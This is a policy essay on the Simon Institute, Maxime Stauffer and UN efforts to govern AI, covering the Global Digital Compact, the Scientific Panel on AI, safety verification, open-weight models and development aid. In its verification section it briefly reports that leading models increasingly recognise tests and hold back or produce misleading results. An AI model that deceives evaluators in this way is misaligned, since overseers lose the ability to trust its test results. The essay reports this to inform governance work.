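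The institute also wanted companies and governments to report AI incidents publicly and in compatible formats, with rights for whistleblowers. The Compact's AI section contains no such commitment. *Governing AI for Humanity*, published the same month by the UN's expert AI Advisory Body, came closer. It recommended a regular policy dialogue where participants would voluntarily share significant incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of state agencies. This is much narrower than the institute's proposal, because a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice might never strain a state agency but would belong in a public database.

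The institute's proposals most closely match the Compact on safety standards. The institute wanted bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization to develop standards that work across countries with different values and laws. In the Compact, states called on standards organisations to promote interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. The UN AI Advisory Body went further and proposed an exchange that would keep a register of standards and identify gaps.

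The institute suggested that standards could draw on Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, but wrongly described it as "a set of hard-coded rules". The method trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, which influence its behaviour without guaranteeing it. A standard that treated these principles as hard limits would give false confidence.

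The Compact thus matches the institute's proposals most closely on training and standards, which the UN routinely works on, and least on the two that would have exposed companies to more outside scrutiny. The South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, reports in *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) that states found even the adopted text hard to agree on.

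### Comments on the drafts

The two ambassadors leading the talks released a first version, the "zero draft", on 1 April 2024. *The Global Digital Compact* (2024), a blog analysis of the second revision, dates their revisions to 15 May and 26 June. The institute sent a seven-page response to the zero draft. According to Schmidt's summary, the institute praised the draft for making precise commitments, proposing four new bodies or mechanisms, and building on what the UN already had.

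It also found four gaps. The draft treated AI as a single technology, although separating narrow from advanced systems would let states control the dangerous ones and share the benefits of the rest. It set no red lines, meaning thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. It overlooked what the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain. It did not specify where and how the international community would make decisions about AI.

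The call for red lines went beyond the 2023 submission, which had asked for audits and standards but not for limits on what companies could build. The adopted Compact has no red lines for advanced AI. It gives states a forum to discuss AI governance but does not create a body with the power to decide it.

According to Digital Watch's profile of the institute, it also responded to later drafts. The profile lists the institute's work on the Compact and on the two UN bodies that came out of it, but no contribution to the Advisory Body.

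### From facilitation to recommendations

In 2021, Stauffer and Seifert decided not to make policy recommendations. The Simon Institute kept to this a year later, writing in its review that "we do not make policy recommendations ourselves". Subject experts would help provide the ideas. The institute held back partly to avoid doing harm, and partly because longtermists generally agreed that they still lacked robust policy ideas.

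The hazards report fits this policy because specialists from four other organisations co-wrote it. The Compact submission does not, because the institute consulted many people but sent the four recommendations under its own name, roughly a year after the review.

Digital Watch explains why the institute narrowed its work to AI, but not why it began to recommend policies. In its 2022 review, the institute said it was building capacity for a time when "well-vetted recommendations can be widely promoted". It may have decided that the time had come, and the UN was openly inviting proposals. But the shortage of good ideas that had made it cautious in 2022 was probably worse for foundation models, which most people had first come across only months earlier, through ChatGPT.

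## Science, safety and access as the basis of global AI governance

Stauffer argues in *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (Xiao, 2026) that AI is neither safe nor equal, and that governing it requires a foundation of science, safety and access. Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai published the interview in March 2026. Stauffer probably gave it in late 2025, since it dates the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to "last year" and describes the UN as having "recently" agreed to set up its Scientific Panel.

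Science means that governments share an account of what AI can do. Safety means that somebody checks whether developers follow safety rules. Access means that poorer countries share in the benefits of AI and can use it themselves. The UN has made the most progress on science.

### A scientific panel for AI

Stauffer compared the Scientific Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The two work very differently, but both review existing research instead of doing their own. Stauffer hopes that regular reports on AI will give governments, companies and campaign groups a shared basis for decisions.

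The IPCC's members are governments. According to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they help to choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Each IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI has 40 individual members, who serve in a personal capacity and report every year, and no government approves their text.

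The UN General Assembly set the Panel's terms in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote. The Panel assesses research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, but may not tell governments what to do. The Secretary-General recommended its 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

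The Panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two members each from the United States and China, the most the rules allow. Some members work outside the country they are listed under. Those listed for Iran, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis all hold posts at American universities.

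The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, only four months after that first meeting. Even a yearly report may be too slow. The Panel cited research finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three to eight times between annual reports. The Panel can publish thematic briefs in the meantime, but these get less scientific scrutiny.

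Besides its 2025 recommendations on the two new UN bodies, the Simon Institute wrote a report on how to structure them. Digital Watch lists this work but doesn't describe what the institute proposed.

### Independence and influence

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel has not yet shown that it is independent. The Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, but the Panel's report contains no declarations from individual members.

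Those declarations matter because some members work for companies that the Panel has to assess. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, and the membership list includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Tucker and colleagues object that readers have to take the Panel's independence on trust, though they do not allege that anyone has captured it.

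They also found an inconsistency in the report. The Panel warned that AI companies largely test their own models, but it relied heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. Some of this reliance is unavoidable because the companies hold much of the evidence, but the Panel could have explained how it accounted for possible bias in that evidence.

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter what the Panel publishes. The resolution gives governments no vote on the text, and the Panel states that it had full discretion over the content. Governments have less direct power, since they appoint the members and can decide whether the Panel continues. The UN may also have some influence. According to Oweke, states did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, but Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat is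 now based there.

But Oweke also worries that isolating the Panel completely from governments could make its findings irrelevant to them. Oweke previously negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have a loose way of guiding the Panel. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The IPCC's approval process is slow, but a government that has agreed to a summary line by line can't easily reject it later. No government is tied to the Scientific Panel's findings in this way, which may matter more for AI, whose effects are harder to measure than those of climate change and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out.

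Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise while states were still negotiating. Experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the report, and a council of 40 member states would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, to approve it or change its wording. No single government could therefore rewrite a finding, though one that disagreed could add a footnote. This would have given states a stake in the report, but any 14 of them could have blocked it.

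States chose a weaker link, in which the co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel's independence is easier to fix than its influence, because it could publish its members' interests and its methods without anyone's permission, while its influence depends on governments. Ressa made the same point to UN News (2026), calling the UN the body that could deal with AI but asking, "will its Member States move?"

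### What a safety regime would have to verify

Stauffer called for "a global safety and verification regime", because no reliable system checks or ensures that developers follow safety protocols. Such a regime would go further than the independent audits the institute proposed in 2023. The Scientific Panel later described the same gap. Companies set their own thresholds for holding back a dangerous model, and government experts mostly see whatever test data the companies choose to share.

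Suppose states agreed that no company may release a model that gives serious help to somebody making a biological weapon. Inspectors would have to know that the company's test for this was hard enough, and there is no common standard for that. They would also have to know that the company released the same model it had tested. They could check this with a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which changes if anyone alters a single number. But the fingerprint would not show whether the company had removed a safety filter that runs outside the model.

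The hardest task would be to establish that the model had not held back during the test. The Scientific Panel reported that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Researchers are developing tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but outside evaluators can use these tools on a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access.

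Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes that auditors get access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Developers of the most capable models could also need independent experts to approve a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before training the system further or releasing it. States would then work towards recognising one another's checks. Most of this is feasible now, and medicines and aircraft already go through independent assessment.

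A ban on training certain models would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find projects that nobody had declared. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe AI. Governments could check such a ban in part by tracking advanced chips through a few suppliers, because one company has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in making them, according to the Scientific Panel. Tracking will work less well if developers learn to get the same results with fewer chips.

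A commentary in UN Today calls verification "close to impossible" because AI is hard to define, measure and monitor. This is too pessimistic about audits, which can establish whether a company did what it promised, but closer to the truth about proving that a model is safe or that no government is secretly training one.

The UN's new bodies are also limited because their mandate excludes military AI. Stauffer described AI as dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A government could keep a dangerous project out of UN discussions by calling it military.

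### Which models should stay closed

Stauffer thinks that open models can spread the benefits of AI but that some should not be open, especially those that terrorists or makers of biological weapons could misuse. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves, then run the model on their own computers and train it further.

An open model is very useful to a country without a leading AI company. A health ministry can adapt the model to a local language and keep patient records in the country, and the developer cannot cut off access. But anyone can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. The Scientific Panel judged that developers of open models have "almost none" of the ability to prevent misuse, and that developers of closed models have the most, but still not enough.

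A developer can also open a closed model later but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This supports Stauffer's case for deciding whether to open a model case by case and testing for dangerous abilities before release. Stauffer did not say who should decide. Companies have commercial reasons to choose either way, and governments have strategic ones.

A rule against open release would affect countries unequally. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as choosing between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese models. They could see a strict rule as a way to protect American companies, even if the biological danger was real. States have made open models one of the Global Dialogue's topics, as part of its work on closing digital divides. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution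 Count* calls this promising but incomplete, because open models could increase vulnerabilities without safeguards.

### Access and aid money

Stauffer sees three risks for poorer countries. The gap between countries that can build advanced models and those that cannot will grow. Within a country such as Egypt or Kenya, the benefits of local AI may go to elites. And most of these countries will have to rely on foreign systems, some of which may be unsafe.

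There is good evidence for the risk of dependence. The Scientific Panel reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. It also found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, so a model that seems safe in California may be less safe in East Africa. Foreign governments can also interrupt access to models. Tucker and colleagues recount that a US export-control order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

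Stauffer's main financial proposal is to widen the definition of official development assistance (ODA), the standard measure of government aid to poorer countries. Stauffer argued that most ODA frameworks exclude digital infrastructure and AI, so the World Bank and Chinese development banks cannot fund AI projects.

That claim is wrong as stated. A committee of donor countries at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, defines ODA. The definition determines what those donors, which don't include China, can count as aid, not what a development bank may finance. The OECD's aid statistics already have a category for information and communication technology. The World Bank lends under its own rules and has financed broadband and digital government for years. It also has a vice-president for digital and AI, who appears among the speakers in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International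 AI Safety Coordination*.

A narrower version of the proposal makes more sense. Donors like to get credit for their aid, so clearer rules on counting AI projects might encourage them to fund more of them. But donors could also take the money from other aid. A government with a fixed aid budget of $5 billion could count a $500 million data centre towards it and cut $500 million from health.

Stauffer also recognised that the debate about capacity building lacks depth and serious cost estimates. Internet infrastructure would be worth building even without AI, so paying for it doesn't settle how to stop AI from permanently excluding poorer countries. Computing power doesn't bring benefits by itself either. The Scientific Panel describes how AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved thousands of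 patients' sight because an existing care network could treat them. In a country without such a network, clinics might be a better first investment than chips.

The Compact also led states to explore a global AI fund. Stauffer supports the fund, and the Panel thinks it may help. The Global Solutions Initiative warns that technology companies could use their contributions to gain political influence or privileged access to new markets.

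### The UN or a smaller group

Stauffer prefers the UN mainly because other forums leave many countries out. Rich countries largely drove the British-led AI safety summits, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the OECD's work on AI, and Stauffer thinks these efforts cannot create a universal and fair system. The Scientific Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in major discussions on governing AI. Their governments will have to enforce many of the rules on how people use AI, and they have more reason to enforce rules they helped write.

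The smaller groups have produced results sooner. According to CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park gave governments a shared vocabulary for the risks of the most advanced AI. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, they committed to a network of AI safety institutes across ten countries and the European Union. But small groups can also lose focus, as when the 2025 summit in Paris turned from safety towards investment.

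Stauffer also co-wrote, with 29 others, a January 2025 memo titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025). It recommended that a smaller group of leading AI countries and companies continue to meet about the most advanced systems, while a wider group discussed AI in the public interest. The summits would also have regular contact with the UN. According to the memo, its authors did not necessarily agree with every recommendation, so it is only weak evidence of Stauffer's own view.

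According to a published summary of his talk at the 2026 Shanghai Forum, *Global AI Governance Should Distinguish Frontier Safety from Local Deployment Adaptation* (Stauffer, 2026), Stauffer argued that China and the United States should take responsibility for the safety of the most advanced models because the two countries have most of the capability. Other countries would focus on how people use AI locally.

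This is close to Nuño Sempere's suggestion in 2022 that an understanding between a few powers might be enough for AI. It is also realistic, since a rule that both the United States and China reject will not restrain the leading developers. But it gives up much of the legitimacy that Stauffer claimed for the UN. An accident with an American or Chinese model could harm people in Kenya, even though their government had no say in how safe the model had to be.

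GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the United States and China are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks, despite their rivalry over almost everything else. Stauffer said that their 2024 talks in Geneva had produced limited results but were not a failure. But the two countries lead separate groupings, Pax Silica for the United States and WAICO for China, and Chatham House concludes that the UN process cannot bind either power.

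Stauffer acknowledged that only about 2% of the UN's publications concern science and technology, and that most member states have no tradition of governing advanced technology. In July 2026, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI rules. She began by saying that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

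### What the Global Dialogue can do

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share good practice, for at most two days a year. Two co-chairs then write a non-binding summary, which governments do not negotiate. This mandate is weaker than the one Stauffer described in the interview, where he presented the Dialogue as a forum for negotiating universal norms and coordinating capacity-building programmes.

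More than 3,000 people attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A three-minute speech from each delegation would have taken more than eight hours, so there was little time to negotiate. The co-chairs' summary records broad themes, such as protecting children and investing in computing power, data and skills in developing countries.

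The meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. This would help a verification regime, though it falls far short of one. An inspector in Brazil could make little use of a Japanese safety report if the two countries meant different things by "high risk".

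Stauffer argues that governments should talk even if the Dialogue produces no norms. Governments that misread one another's plans for AI could escalate a trade dispute or something worse, and Stauffer thinks they need to talk most when they trust each other least. An annual meeting can help, but the Dialogue excludes military AI, where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

The second Global Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs have a stronger mandate. They must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Compact, when states may also decide whether the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel continue. António Guterres leaves office as UN Secretary-General at the end of 2026. Chatham House points out that his successor could give the Dialogue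 less priority but could not abolish it unilaterally, because the General Assembly created it.
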